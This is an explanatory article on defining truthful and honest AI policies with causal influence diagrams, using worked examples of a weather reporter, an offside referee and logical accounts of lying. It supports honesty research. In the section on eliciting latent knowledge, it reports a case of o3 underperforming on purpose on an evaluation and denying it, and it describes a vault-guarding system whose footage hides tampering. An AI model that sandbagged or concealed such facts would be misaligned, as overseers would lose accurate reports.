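# Truthful and honest policies in causal influence diagrams

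## Influence diagrams, and the difference between truth and honesty

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an agent, which may be a person or a computer program, observes and decides, what earns it a reward, and which of these things cause which others. AI safety researchers use CIDs to work out how a system that learns from rewards will behave. They also use them to define truthfulness and honesty, two properties that people want from a system's answers. An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the agent believes.

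Causal influence diagrams grew out of two older tools. One is the influence diagram, which Howard and Matheson described in 1981 and which decision analysts use to model the effects of a choice. Its arrows need not represent causes. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter examined its failings as a way to represent cause and effect and proposed a stricter form. The other tool is Judea Pearl's causal graph, in which an arrow means that one variable affects another. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) built on both and required every arrow to follow the causal structure of the environment. Decision analysts drew diagrams to help people decide well, whereas Everitt and colleagues draw them to predict what a machine learning system will do after training on a given objective.

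### The weather reporter's diagram

A small example from research published in June 2026 involves a weather reporter who cannot see the sky. The reporter has some measurements and earns a reward for correctly answering a question about the weather. The diagram needs five variables. The numbers in this example are only illustrative.

Sunshine is a chance variable, which means that the environment, not the agent, determines its value. It has two values, sun and no sun, and in this example the sun shines with probability 0.6. The measurements are also a chance variable. They come from a light sensor that reads either bright or dull, and because the reading depends on sunshine, an arrow runs from sunshine to measurements. The sensor reads bright on 90% of sunny occasions and on 20% of the others. The question is a third chance variable, and its value is the name of whatever the questioner wants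 to know about, which for now is always sunshine.

The answer is a decision variable, the only variable the reporter controls. Arrows run into it from the measurements and the question. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the agent knows the value of that variable when it decides. No arrow runs from sunshine to the answer, because the reporter cannot look outside. The reward is a utility variable, a number that the agent tries to make as large as possible on average. Utility variables have no arrows leading out of them.

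| Variable | Kind | Arrows into it from | What the diagram specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | chance | nothing | sun 0.6, no sun 0.4 |
| Measurements | chance | sunshine | bright with probability 0.9 in sun, 0.2 without |
| Question | chance | nothing | about sunshine |
| Answer | decision | measurements, question | no probabilities |
| Reward | utility | sunshine, measurements, question, answer | 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one |

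The graph is a directed acyclic graph, where "acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the graph alone gives only the causal structure, and Everitt and colleagues use the name CID for just the graph. Later work on honesty also includes in the CID the probabilities for every variable except the decision.

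A policy fills that gap. It is a rule that gives the probability of each answer for each thing the reporter may observe. "Say sun when the sensor reads bright, and no sun when it reads dull" is a policy, and so is "say sun whatever happens", or a rule that tosses a coin. Once a policy is in place, every variable has a probability given the variables that point into it, and multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete course of events. Writing s, m, q, d and u for the values of sunshine, measurements, question, answer and reward, and π for the policy:

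P(s, m, q, d, u) = P(s) × P(m | s) × P(q) × π(d | m, q) × P(u | s, m, q, d)

This is the joint distribution, which we can use to calculate the expected reward of any policy. A reporter who follows the sensor is right when there is sun and a bright reading, with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and when there is no sun and a dull reading, with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The reporter is wrong in the other two cases, so the expected reward is 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86. Always saying "sun" has an expected reward of 0.60. Following the sensor is the optimal policy. The probability of sunshine is 0.6 under every policy because no arrows lead from the answer to the weather.

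### Interventions, and what an agent cannot see

The causal reading of the arrows matters when something interferes with the set-up. Normally, if the sensor reads dull, the probability of sun falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.32), or about 0.16. But if the sensor reads dull because somebody has thrown a cloth over it, the probability of sun is still 0.6, since the cloth doesn't affect the weather. Covering the sensor is an intervention. It fixes the measurements at one value and cuts them off from their usual cause, while leaving everything upstream unchanged. We could not distinguish the two cases using a diagram whose arrows recorded only correlations.

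A soft intervention changes the rule that generates a variable but still lets the variable vary. For example, moving the same sensor to a rainy valley lowers the probability of sun to 0.1. The sensor works as before, but the sun is shining for only one in three bright readings, since 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18) = 1/3. Following the sensor, which was the best policy at the old station, earns 0.81 in the valley, while always saying "no sun" earns 0.90. Researchers use interventions like this to represent a change in circumstances, such as a system's move from training to use.

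Sunshine is latent for the reporter, meaning that the reporter does not observe it directly when deciding. The measurements are observable, so the diagram has an information link from them to the decision but none from sunshine. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes that leaving out this link is what makes a variable latent. A modeller can represent uncertainty about how the world works in the same way. If the reporter does not know whether the station bought a good sensor or a cheap one, the modeller adds a chance variable for the sensor's quality, gives it a prior probability and draws no link from it to the answer. The reporter can then reason about the sensor as well as the weather.

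Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. A station manager with a window can see whether it is sunny and base the reporter's pay on that, but a manager in a basement has to judge the answers by something else. If the question is about the sensor reading instead, a manager in the basement who has a copy of the readings can check the answer.

### Two models of one environment

So far, one set of numbers has described both the weather and the reporter's beliefs about it, but the two can differ. The objective model, M*, is the diagram that describes the environment as it is, and the subjective model, M^A, describes it as the agent believes it to be.

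A reporter who has just arrived from a desert town might understand the sensor perfectly but still assume that the sun shines 95% of the time. When the sensor reads dull, the probability of sun is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.04), or about 0.70, under the reporter's subjective model, but 0.16 under the objective model. If asked about the weather then, the reporter says "sun" in good faith and is wrong about five times out of six.

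Other fields need the same separation. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) adds the agent's model of reality to the causal graph as one more variable, so the notation can distinguish between the utility an agent expects an act to yield and the utility it actually yields on average. The work on honesty instead uses two separate diagrams, which are easy to compare variable by variable.

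Two assumptions relate the diagrams. The first is that both contain the same variables. The reporter may be wrong about how often the sun shines, or about whether the sensor responds to it, but sunshine is a variable in both diagrams. The second is that the agent makes no mistake about what it observes. The same information links run into the decision in both diagrams, and if the sensor reads dull, the reporter believes that it reads dull.

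Under these assumptions, the agent's belief about a variable, given what it has seen, is a definite probability. The second assumption loses little generality. If a reporter misreads dials, the modeller can treat the reading the reporter perceived as the observed variable, and the true reading as a latent variable that influences it. The first assumption loses much more generality, for reasons that come from the problem the definitions were meant to address.

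### Saying what is true and saying what one believes

The reporter from the desert is not lying when it says "sun" while the sensor reads dull, though that answer is usually wrong. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore also truthful. The desert reporter is honest but deluded. A reporter who expects rain but says "sun" to please a beach resort that advertises on the station is dishonest, even if the answer turns out to be true.

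A system that says nothing and believes nothing passes all three tests, as Evans and colleagues observe, so a developer also has to aim for useful answers. The reporter in the diagram can stay silent only if the modeller includes silence as a possible answer, because the answer always takes some value.

Evans and colleagues prefer that society hold AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty, and their reasons show why honesty is hard to define. Checking whether a statement is honest requires knowing what the system believes, whereas checking whether it is true requires only facts about the world. A developer who wanted a system to lie undetected could build one that nobody can interpret. It is also not always clear whose beliefs count. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that other staff know to be false, in which case the company has arguably lied even though the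 spokesperson has not. Finally, if a rule enforces only honesty, a system that gains from a falsehood can comply by coming to believe it.

These are good reasons when a regulator can find out the truth, but they weaken when nobody can. Evans and colleagues compare people judging the statements of far more capable systems to a hunter-gatherer judging whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. A limited agent also cannot always be right, though it can always say what it thinks. Evans and colleagues allow for this by asking systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system of its time should have recognised as too likely to be false. But somebody still has to decide what the system should have recognised. People who know less than the system they are questioning want it to tell them what it believes.

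### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned that wish into a research problem. They imagine an AI system that runs a vault and protects a diamond. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out a series whose predicted footage looks good to the owner. The footage may look good because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. A system that predicts the doctored footage accurately must in some sense have registered the tampering. The problem is to train it to report this when the owner asks. In the diagram, the state of the diamond is latent for the owner, like sunshine for the manager in the basement, so no training reward can depend on it directly. People can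 reward right answers in the cases they understand, but a system that has learned to give whatever answer a human would give does equally well in those cases.

The worry now extends to working systems. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, from October 2025, cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional evaluation and then denied doing so when asked.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a trained model not to give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. They acknowledged that they had no formal definition of knowledge, offered a list of informal signs, and left the verdict to human judgment. They also listed defining honesty among the questions they were not taking up. An informal standard was enough for their process, in which one person proposes a training method and another looks for a case where it plainly fails. They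 found such a case for every method they tried. But proving that a method succeeds, or that no method of a certain kind can, requires specifying exactly which answers count as honest, and the objective and subjective models supply the terms for doing so.

The results about honest answers hold only for agents that share the questioner's concepts, because the first assumption gives both diagrams the same variables. ARC describes the core difficulty of the problem as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The owner of the vault thinks of the diamond as one object that is either inside the vault or in a robber's bag. The system's model might have no such object, only a separate variable for what occupies each point in space, and somebody would have to work out which pattern of values means "the diamond is in the vault". Researchers call this ontology mismatch. Using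 the same variables in both diagrams presupposes that this translation has already succeeded.

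## The offside referee: defining truthful and honest policies

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the objective and subjective models to define truthfulness and honesty, each at the level of a single answer, a policy and an agent. The weather reporter comes from the same paper.

An answer to a question about a variable is truthful if it equals the variable's real value, and a policy is truthful if every answer it produces is. In this framework, an agent is a rule that supplies a policy for every intervention on the environment. A weather reporter who follows the sensor at the old station and ignores it in the rainy valley is therefore one agent with two policies. The agent is truthful only if its policy is truthful under every intervention.

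Honesty has the same levels but a different test for the single answer. An answer is honest if it is the agent's best guess. Writing Y for the variable, o for what the agent observes and P^A for probability in the subjective model, the answer y is honest if

P^A(Y = y | o) ≥ P^A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

In words, the agent considers y at least as probable as any other value, given what it has observed. An honest policy gives only honest answers, and an honest agent has an honest policy under every intervention.

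### The same criteria as probabilities

For their proofs, Friedl and colleagues restate both criteria in terms of probability. Let D be the answer and Q the question, and let P* be probability in the objective model once the agent's policy is in place. A policy is truthful about Y if

P*(D ≠ y and Y = y | Q = "Y") = 0 for every value y

In words, when somebody asks about Y, the probability that Y has a certain value and the agent gives a different answer is zero.

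Honesty needs one more ingredient, a best-guess function f. For each thing the agent might observe, f gives the value that the agent then finds most probable:

f(o) = the value y that makes P^A(Y = y | o) largest

Writing O for the observed variables, a policy is honest about Y if

P*(D ≠ y and f(o) = y | O = o and Q = "Y") = 0 for every observation o and every value y

In words, whatever the agent observes, when somebody asks about Y, the probability that it gives an answer other than its best guess is zero.

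Both conditions use the objective model, because an agent's answer is a fact about the world even if the agent is wrong about everything else. Only f depends on the subjective model. If we replace f(o) with the real value of Y, the condition for honesty becomes the condition for truthfulness. The function f therefore makes honesty harder to check than truth, which is the difficulty Evans and colleagues raised.

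### A referee who trusts the linesmen

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between truthful and honest policies with a football referee who must decide whether a player was offside, which roughly means too far forward when a teammate passed the ball. The referee relies on linesmen, who raise a flag when they think a player is offside and are 99% accurate. In the diagram, offside is a latent variable, the flag is an observation and the call is the decision. If the linesmen flag a player who was onside and the referee follows them, the call is honest but not truthful.

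The example has no prior probability or calculation, so the arithmetic below is an addition. Suppose that half of the players the referee judges are offside, and that the linesmen are wrong equally often about offside and onside players.

| Player | Flag | Probability | Call if the referee follows the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| offside | up | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | right |
| offside | down | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | wrong |
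| onside | up | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | wrong |
| onside | down | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | right |

The probability that a player is offside and the referee calls them onside is 0.005, and the probability of the opposite error is the same. Following the flag therefore errs 1% of the time, so it is not a truthful policy. A truthful policy must never err, and even a referee who is wrong once in a million calls fails the criterion.

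To check honesty, we need the referee's best guesses. This referee's subjective model is accurate, so the probability of offside is 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99 when the flag is up and 0.01 when it is down. The best guess is "offside" in the first case and "onside" in the second. A referee who follows the flag always reports the best guess, so the policy is honest.

That result depends on the prior. If a fraction p of the players are offside, then a raised flag makes the probability of offside

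0.99p / (0.99p + 0.01(1 − p))

which is more than one half only if p is above 0.01. Suppose the referee has to rule on every pass in the match, and that only 0.5% of them involve an offside player. When the flag goes up, the probability of offside is now 0.00495 / (0.00495 + 0.00995), or about 0.33, because two flags out of three are false alarms. The referee's best guess is "onside" whether the flag is up or down, so the honest policy ignores the linesmen. It also errs less often, 0.5% of the time instead of 1%.

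A referee who follows the flag in this match is dishonest under the definition, because he calls players offside when he thinks they are probably onside. Whether an answer is honest depends on which variable the question is about. If the question were about the flag, which the referee can see, he would be honest in passing on what the linesman signalled.

### A referee who suspects a bribe

In a second version of the story, the linesmen are always right, but the referee believes that somebody has bribed them and that their flags show only which team they want to win. His subjective model has no arrow from offside to the flag. A player scores from an onside position, the linesmen correctly keep their flags down, and the referee disallows the goal. Because he believes in the bribe, Friedl and colleagues count the call as honest, though it is not truthful.

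The suspicion explains the call only if the referee also expected offside to begin with. If the flag carries no information, his probability for offside stays at its prior value whether the flag is up or down. With a prior of 0.4 (the numbers are again an addition to the example), he would allow every goal. Suppose instead that his prior is 0.6, while in reality half of the players are offside. His best guess is then "offside" every time, so the honest policy is to call every player offside, which is wrong about every onside player and so about half the time.

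If this referee followed his linesmen anyway, he would never be wrong, so his policy would be truthful. But it would be dishonest, because whenever the flag stayed down he would say "onside" while believing, with probability 0.6, that the player was offside. His honest policy is untruthful, so he has no policy that is both truthful and honest.

The two referees go wrong for different reasons. The first lacks information, and nobody in his position could have done better. The second has all the information he needs, but his model of the world is bad. We can expect an agent's honest answers to be true only when it has neither problem.

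### A prisoner who tells the truth by accident

If the second referee followed a flag he distrusts, he would be saying true things that he does not believe. Jean-Paul Sartre's short story *The Wall* centers on an answer of this kind. During the Spanish Civil War, Fascist soldiers ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is staying with relatives, but he tells the soldiers that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and they find him. Ibbieta lied by the usual philosophical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out, even though what he said was true and he did not deceive anyone about where Gris was.

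*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) turns the story into a computer model to compare what different moral theories imply about lying. In its stylised version, the soldiers ask twice. The prisoner first answers "Madrid", which is false, and then "the cemetery". The model contains one list of the prisoner's beliefs and one of the facts. An answer is honest if it is on the first list and true if it is on the second. The lists serve the same purpose as the subjective and objective models, but with certainties instead of probabilities.

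Crossing the two tests gives four combinations, to which Icard and colleagues attach these names:

| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes it | objective truth: the first referee follows a correct flag | erroneous truth: the first referee follows a mistaken flag |
| The speaker does not believe it | erroneous lie: "the cemetery" | objective lie: "Madrid" |

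An "erroneous truth" is thus a false statement that the speaker believes. The prisoner told both lies to protect Gris, but the second got Gris killed. In the model, saying "Madrid" is permissible and saying "the cemetery" is wrong under a theory that judges an act by its actual results, while both are wrong under Kant's absolute ban on lying.

The table classifies single answers, and a policy is less likely than a single answer to be truthful by luck. Suppose Gris keeps moving and spends one night in five at the cemetery. A prisoner who always says "the cemetery" answers truthfully on those nights, but the policy gives a false answer with probability 0.8, so it is not truthful. The policy would be truthful only if Gris were certain to be in the cemetery, and even then it would be dishonest.

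The meaning of "truthful" varies between fields. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011), a logical study of lying, uses it as a synonym for "honest", so a truthful announcement can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the word the same way. Friedl and colleagues, like Evans and colleagues, call an answer truthful when it is true.

### Ties and impossible observations

If exactly 1% of the players are offside, the first referee considers "offside" and "onside" equally likely after seeing a raised flag, and the two versions of the honesty criterion may disagree. The first version requires only that no other value be more probable than the answer, so both answers are honest. The second uses the function f, which must pick one value, and Friedl and colleagues do not specify how it breaks ties. If it picks "onside", then "offside" is dishonest, even though the referee finds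 it just as likely. The simplest fix is to let f return the set of all the most probable values and require an answer from that set.

Ties matter, even though the slightest change in the prior breaks this one, because an agent that knows nothing relevant will often be in a tie. Suppose the suspicious referee has a prior of 0.5. He thinks the flags are uninformative, so his credence in offside stays at 0.5 on every call. Under the first version, any policy is then honest, including tossing a coin or always favouring the home team.

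The second version of the criterion also covers observations with probability zero, and conditioning on one means dividing by zero. This does little harm in the objective model, because an observation that never occurs cannot lead to a dishonest answer. The modeller can leave such observations out, as Friedl and colleagues do in some of their other definitions.

The subjective model is more of a problem. Suppose the referee is certain that the home team is paying the linesmen and that they will never flag one of its players, but then a linesman does. The event was possible in reality but had probability zero in the referee's model, so the model does not determine what he believes afterwards. He has no best guess, and none of his answers is honest or dishonest. The two assumptions relating the models are meant to keep the agent's beliefs well defined, but they are not quite enough. Either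 the agent must also give nonzero probability to everything it might see, or the modeller must specify what it would believe after seeing something it had ruled out.

### One answer from many probabilities

A referee who is 51% sure of offside gives the same honest answer as one who is 99% sure. Friedl and colleagues point out that an agent can understand a question about an uncertain variable in at least four ways:

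- Is there a value that you believe to be the real one?
- How probable do you think some or all of the values are?
- What value do you expect on average?
- What is your best guess?

They adopt the fourth reading and note that the others would need different definitions of honesty. They prefer plain statements to probabilities because statements are conceptually clearer and because language models mostly make statements when they talk to people.

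The readings can lead to very different answers. Suppose we ask a referee how many attackers were offside, and he assigns probability 0.4 to none, 0.3 to one and 0.3 to two. On the first reading he might reply that there is no such value, because he does not believe any of the three outright. On the second he would list the probabilities. On the third he would say 0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, although his best guess is "none".

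If we then ask the same referee whether anybody was offside, he must answer "yes", because he thinks the probability is 0.6. This contradicts his earlier answer of "none", though both answers are honest under the definition. His beliefs are consistent, but he reduces them to a best guess separately for each question. An agent that contradicts itself under questioning is therefore not necessarily dishonest in this sense. The referee also thinks his honest "none" is more likely to be false than true.

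Proper scoring rules already reward the second kind of answer. They score a forecaster on the reported probabilities and the actual outcome, so that the forecaster expects the highest score from reporting his or her real beliefs. Friedl and colleagues cite a proof by Claudio Heinrich that no such rule exists for the most probable value of a continuous quantity. When there are only a few possible answers, giving one point for a right answer is enough to reward choosing the most probable one. A referee who is 99% sure of offside expects 0.99 points for saying so and 0.01 for denying it. Scoring rules also work only while the rewards continue, but ELK (eliciting latent knowledge) calls for an agent that stays honest even when honesty isn't rewarded.

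Stating only a best guess may also be less than fully honest when a lot depends on it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026), by two of the same researchers and a philosopher, gives the example of Norma, who has read the weather report and believes that it will not rain. Bob asks her because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain. Norma forms her beliefs carefully, but she knows that a few of them turn out to be wrong, and that Bob would not risk his safety on this one if he knew how good her evidence was. If she just says that it won't rain, she is reporting her best guess, but Nejati-Mehr and colleagues judge that she is not being fully honest. The same words are fine if Bob only wants to know whether to take an umbrella on a short walk. The formula for an honest policy classifies both cases the same way because it includes nothing about the listener.

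### Lies, silence and half-truths in logic

Logicians have given dishonesty a finer classification. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use a logic that can express what an agent believes, what it intends and what it communicates to another agent. Speaker a lies to hearer b about a statement σ if

C_ab σ and B_a ¬σ and I_a B_b σ

In words, a communicates σ to b, believes that σ is false, and intends b to believe σ. Sakama and colleagues define other kinds of act using the same elements. The last column of this table applies the best-guess criterion to each of them. Here "believes" means "considers more probable than not", except for bullshit, where the speaker has no belief either way.

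| Act | Conditions in Sakama and colleagues | Under the best-guess criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere statement | says σ and believes it | honest |
| Lie | says σ, believes it is false, intends the hearer to believe it | dishonest, unless σ is still the best guess |
| Bullshit | says σ, believes neither σ nor its opposite | honest if σ happens to be the best guess |
| Withholding information | believes σ, does not say it, intends the hearer not to believe it | depends on how the modeller treats silence |
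| Half-truth | says σ and believes it, intends the hearer to infer something false | honest |

The exception in the second row is the referee who says no attackers were offside. He thinks this is probably false, and he may well want people to believe it, so he can meet all three conditions for a lie while giving his honest best guess. This can happen only with three or more possible answers, because with two, an answer the agent thinks is probably false is never its best guess.

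#### Silence

A job applicant who keeps quiet about a criminal record is withholding information. If the modeller includes silence as a possible answer, it counts as both untruthful and dishonest, because it never equals the real value or the best guess. A referee who says "I couldn't see" would also fail both criteria, even though that may be the most candid answer he can give. Silence does pass the tests of Evans and colleagues, however.

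Neither verdict seems right for every case. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that the right one depends on the purpose of the conversation. A therapist who keeps personal opinions private is not being dishonest, because the patient is there to understand their own thinking. People can also be more honest than anyone expects. Footballers such as Robbie Fowler and Miroslav Klose won praise for correcting a referee's mistake in their favour, although professional players do not usually lose anyone's trust by keeping quiet. A criterion that covers only answers to questions does not apply to such cases, because the referee had not asked.

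#### Misleading truths

Sakama and colleagues give the example of a man who wants to marry his girlfriend and tells her that he has a permanent job, but not that the company is almost bankrupt. He hopes she will conclude that his income is secure, which he does not believe. If the question was whether he has a permanent job, his answer is both truthful and honest under the definitions of Friedl and colleagues.

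Whether other misleading truths count as truthful and honest depends on the values that variables in the diagram can take. According to an old story that Nejati-Mehr and colleagues retell, St Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors, who did not recognise him, asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. If the variable for his location has two values, near and far, his answer is truthful and honest, but if its values are exact positions, "not far away" is not a possible answer. Friedl and colleagues assume that every question refers unambiguously to one variable. Athanasius escaped because his persecutors' question was ambiguous.

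In another well-known example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Her reply fails both criteria because it is not the answer "yes". It seems right to count her as dishonest, but any irrelevant remark would have failed for the same reason. If John had asked how Valentino was, the same reply would have met both criteria, and it might have misled him just as much.

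Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that belief alone is not enough to define honesty. For them, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. Honesty is therefore a matter of degree. Athanasius was less dishonest than a liar would have been, but less honest than if he had given his name. The same words can also be honest towards one listener and dishonest towards another. In one example, Moritz tells two friends to meet him at 16:15. One is always fifteen minutes late, and the other understands that he means 16:30. Moritz is honest with the second friend and dishonest with the first. The best-guess criterion cannot capture this difference, because if the question is when Moritz expects to be there, "16:15" is a dishonest answer whichever friend he gives it to.

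The broader account fits ordinary usage better, but it is harder to apply. To use it, we would need to know the purpose of the conversation, what is at stake for the listener, and what the speaker believes. To use the best-guess criterion, we need to know only what the speaker believes, though even that is often hard to find out.

#### Speakers with no belief either way

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshit" to mean statements by people who do not care whether what they say is true. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a financial consultant who charges by the hour and advises clients to buy shares without knowing whether that is a good idea. Van Ditmarsch uses "bluffing" for an announcement by a speaker who is uncertain whether it is true. Some formal definitions do not require an intention to deceive. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated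 notions* (2016) points out that Martin Caminada's 2009 definition includes neither this intention nor a listener. *The Polite Liar* (2025) extends Frankfurt's idea to language models, arguing that a process can produce bullshit without a bullshitter if it rewards statements for sounding convincing, whether or not they are accurate.

Icard and colleagues' model cannot represent such speakers, because it treats anything missing from the prisoner's list of beliefs as something he thinks is false. Causal influence diagrams have a different difficulty, which is that the agent assigns a probability to every value and so has a best guess unless there is a tie. A consultant who gives shares a 0.501 probability of rising is honest if he predicts a rise and dishonest if he predicts a fall, although he hardly has an opinion. If "belief" meant something close to certainty, both predictions would be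 bullshit.

The criterion for a policy also ignores why the agent gives its answers. A referee might always call what the crowd is shouting for, while the crowd always agrees with the flag. He does not care whether he is right, but every call matches his best guess, so his policy is honest. The criterion for an agent is stricter, because it applies under every intervention. The referee fails it because, if the crowd shouted against the flag, he would make calls he does not believe.

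### Does a lie need an intention to deceive?

The best-guess criterion does not mention intention, but Sakama and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the speaker has a certain intention. They follow the traditional philosophical definition, which has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

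The last condition excludes jokes, fiction and polite formulas. If a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", knowing the visitor will understand that she does not want to see anyone, the servant is not lying. But if the variable is whether Madam is at home, the answer is dishonest under the best-guess criterion. To avoid this, a modeller would have to treat the visitor's question as being about whether she will see him.

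The intention condition can also exclude statements that should count as lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a crime boss who discovers that one of his men is a police informant and tells him that the organisation has no informants. The boss cannot hope that the man will believe this, but he wants the man to think that the boss believes it. To count this as a lie, Sakama and colleagues add a second definition, in which the speaker intends the listener to form a belief about what the speaker believes. The best-guess criterion needs no such change, because the boss says the opposite of what he thinks.

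Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of lying should include a condition on intention. Some say that a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant is lying, even if the witness doesn't intend anybody to believe it. Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves intention out of his logic, and Icard and colleagues replace it with a mismatch between statement and belief.

It is practical to do the same for a trained system, because we may be able to find out what it believes without knowing what it is trying to achieve. The drawback is that an innocent slip counts as dishonesty. Suppose a referee who sees a raised flag, and is 99% sure of offside, says "offside" 99 times in 100 and "onside" once. He may have no wish to mislead anyone, and over many calls his answers would show exactly how sure he is. But his policy departs from his best guess with probability 0.01, so it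 is not honest. Any program that picks its answers at random in proportion to its beliefs has the same problem. Allowing a small error rate would fix this, but someone would have to choose the rate, and a system could then lie rarely and still count as honest.

Intending to deceive is also different from succeeding, and a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. Sakama and colleagues treat deception separately from lying because deception requires the hearer to come to believe, or go on believing, something false.

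## The jammed wind gauge: when a capable agent's honest answers are true

An honest referee can be wrong because he lacks information or because he misreads it. Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent with neither problem gives honest answers that are also true. To illustrate the skill this takes, they use the example of a weather reporter whose wind gauge breaks.

The reporter answers questions about the wind using measurements from one weather station, including a wind gauge, and earns a point when its answer agrees with what a second station observes. While the gauge works, the best policy is to repeat its reading. Then the gauge jams and shows "no wind" in any weather, and the reporter finds out. A robustly capable reporter now ignores the gauge and bases its answer on how often the wind blows or on the other measurements.

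Suppose the wind blows on 70% of days, and it rains on 80% of windy days and 20% of still days. The weather figures in this section are additions to the example.

| Policy after the jam | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| repeat the gauge's "no wind" | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| always say "wind" | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| say "wind" if it rains and "no wind" if it is dry | 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80 | 0 |

Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best available policy. An agent clears a capability threshold if its regret stays below a certain level under every intervention considered, and a robustly capable agent has no regret under any of them. A reporter that always repeats the gauge's reading has no regret while the gauge works, but has a regret of 0.50 after it jams.

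### Guessable and knowable variables

Even the best of these policies is wrong one day in five. More skill would not help, because the measurements no longer contain the answer. Friedl and colleagues define the missing property in two ways. A variable Y is knowable if, for every observation o that can occur, there is a value y with P*(Y = y | O = o) = 1. It is guessable if every such observation meets two conditions:

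1. One value y is more probable than any other.
2. The probability of observing o while Y has some other value is zero, or P*(O = o and Y ≠ y) = 0.

A short proof shows that the two properties are equivalent, although guessability sounds weaker because it seems to require only a best guess that turns out to be right.

If a variable is guessable, then P*(O = o and Y ≠ y) = 0 by the second condition. Dividing by P*(O = o), which is positive, gives P*(Y ≠ y | O = o) = 0. So y has probability 1 given the observation, and the variable is knowable.

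Now suppose the variable is knowable. If y has probability 1 given o, every other value has probability 0, so y is the most probable value and the first condition holds. Multiplying P*(Y ≠ y | O = o) = 0 by P*(O = o) gives zero, so the second condition holds too.

When the gauge works perfectly, the wind is guessable. After the gauge jams, "wind" is still the more probable value when it rains, and "no wind" when it is dry, so the first condition holds. The second condition fails because it rains without wind on 6% of days and the wind blows without rain on 14%.

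Noise also prevents guessability, however skilled the agent is, as with the referee whose linesmen were 99% accurate. With three gauges that are each right 99% of the time and fail independently, a reporter who goes with the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. Adding more gauges would lower the error rate, but never to zero.

### Working out a model from an agent's choices

The other half of the argument concerns the agent's beliefs. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent has low regret under a large set of interventions, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's policies alone.

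The method finds the point at which the agent's answer changes. Suppose a reporter has no measurements and earns a point for correctly saying whether the wind is blowing. The wind naturally blows with probability 0.7. An experimenter leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise forces the air to be still, which is impossible with real weather but a legitimate intervention on a diagram. The probability of wind is then 0.7q. The reporter knows q, so a reporter with no regret says "no wind" when 0.7q is below one half and "wind" when it is above. The answer switches at q = 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.714. An observer who doesn't know how often the wind blows can vary q, watch for the switch, and calculate 0.5 / 0.714 ≈ 0.7.

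The observer can find causes in the same way. Suppose the switch comes at 0.556 when the experimenter holds a storm front in place, and at 0.833 when the experimenter keeps fronts away. The probability of wind is then 0.9 with a front and 0.6 without one, so the graph must have an arrow from fronts to wind. The observer can also work out that a front is present on one day in three, because 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.7. Richens and Everitt's proof works backwards in this way from the reward to its causes, then to their causes, until it has recovered the graph and all the probabilities. It uses interventions that change a variable without depending on any other variable, for example by fixing, shifting or reversing its value, and random mixtures of these interventions.

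An imperfect reporter might switch too early or too late. With regret of up to 0.05, the switch could come anywhere between 0.679 and 0.75, and the observer's estimate of the probability of wind would lie between 0.667 and 0.737. With regret of up to 0.01, the estimate would lie between 0.693 and 0.707. In general, when the regret is small, the error shrinks in proportion to it. The observer may miss weak causes but will not add arrows that do not exist.

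#### Assumptions and a test

The proof requires that the decision not affect anything else that influences the reward. A weather report meets this condition, but a traffic report might not, because drivers who hear about congestion take other roads. The proof also requires that the best policy depend on how the environment behaves. If the reporter could see the wind directly, "say what you see" would be the best policy in every climate, and its answers would reveal nothing about how often the wind blows.

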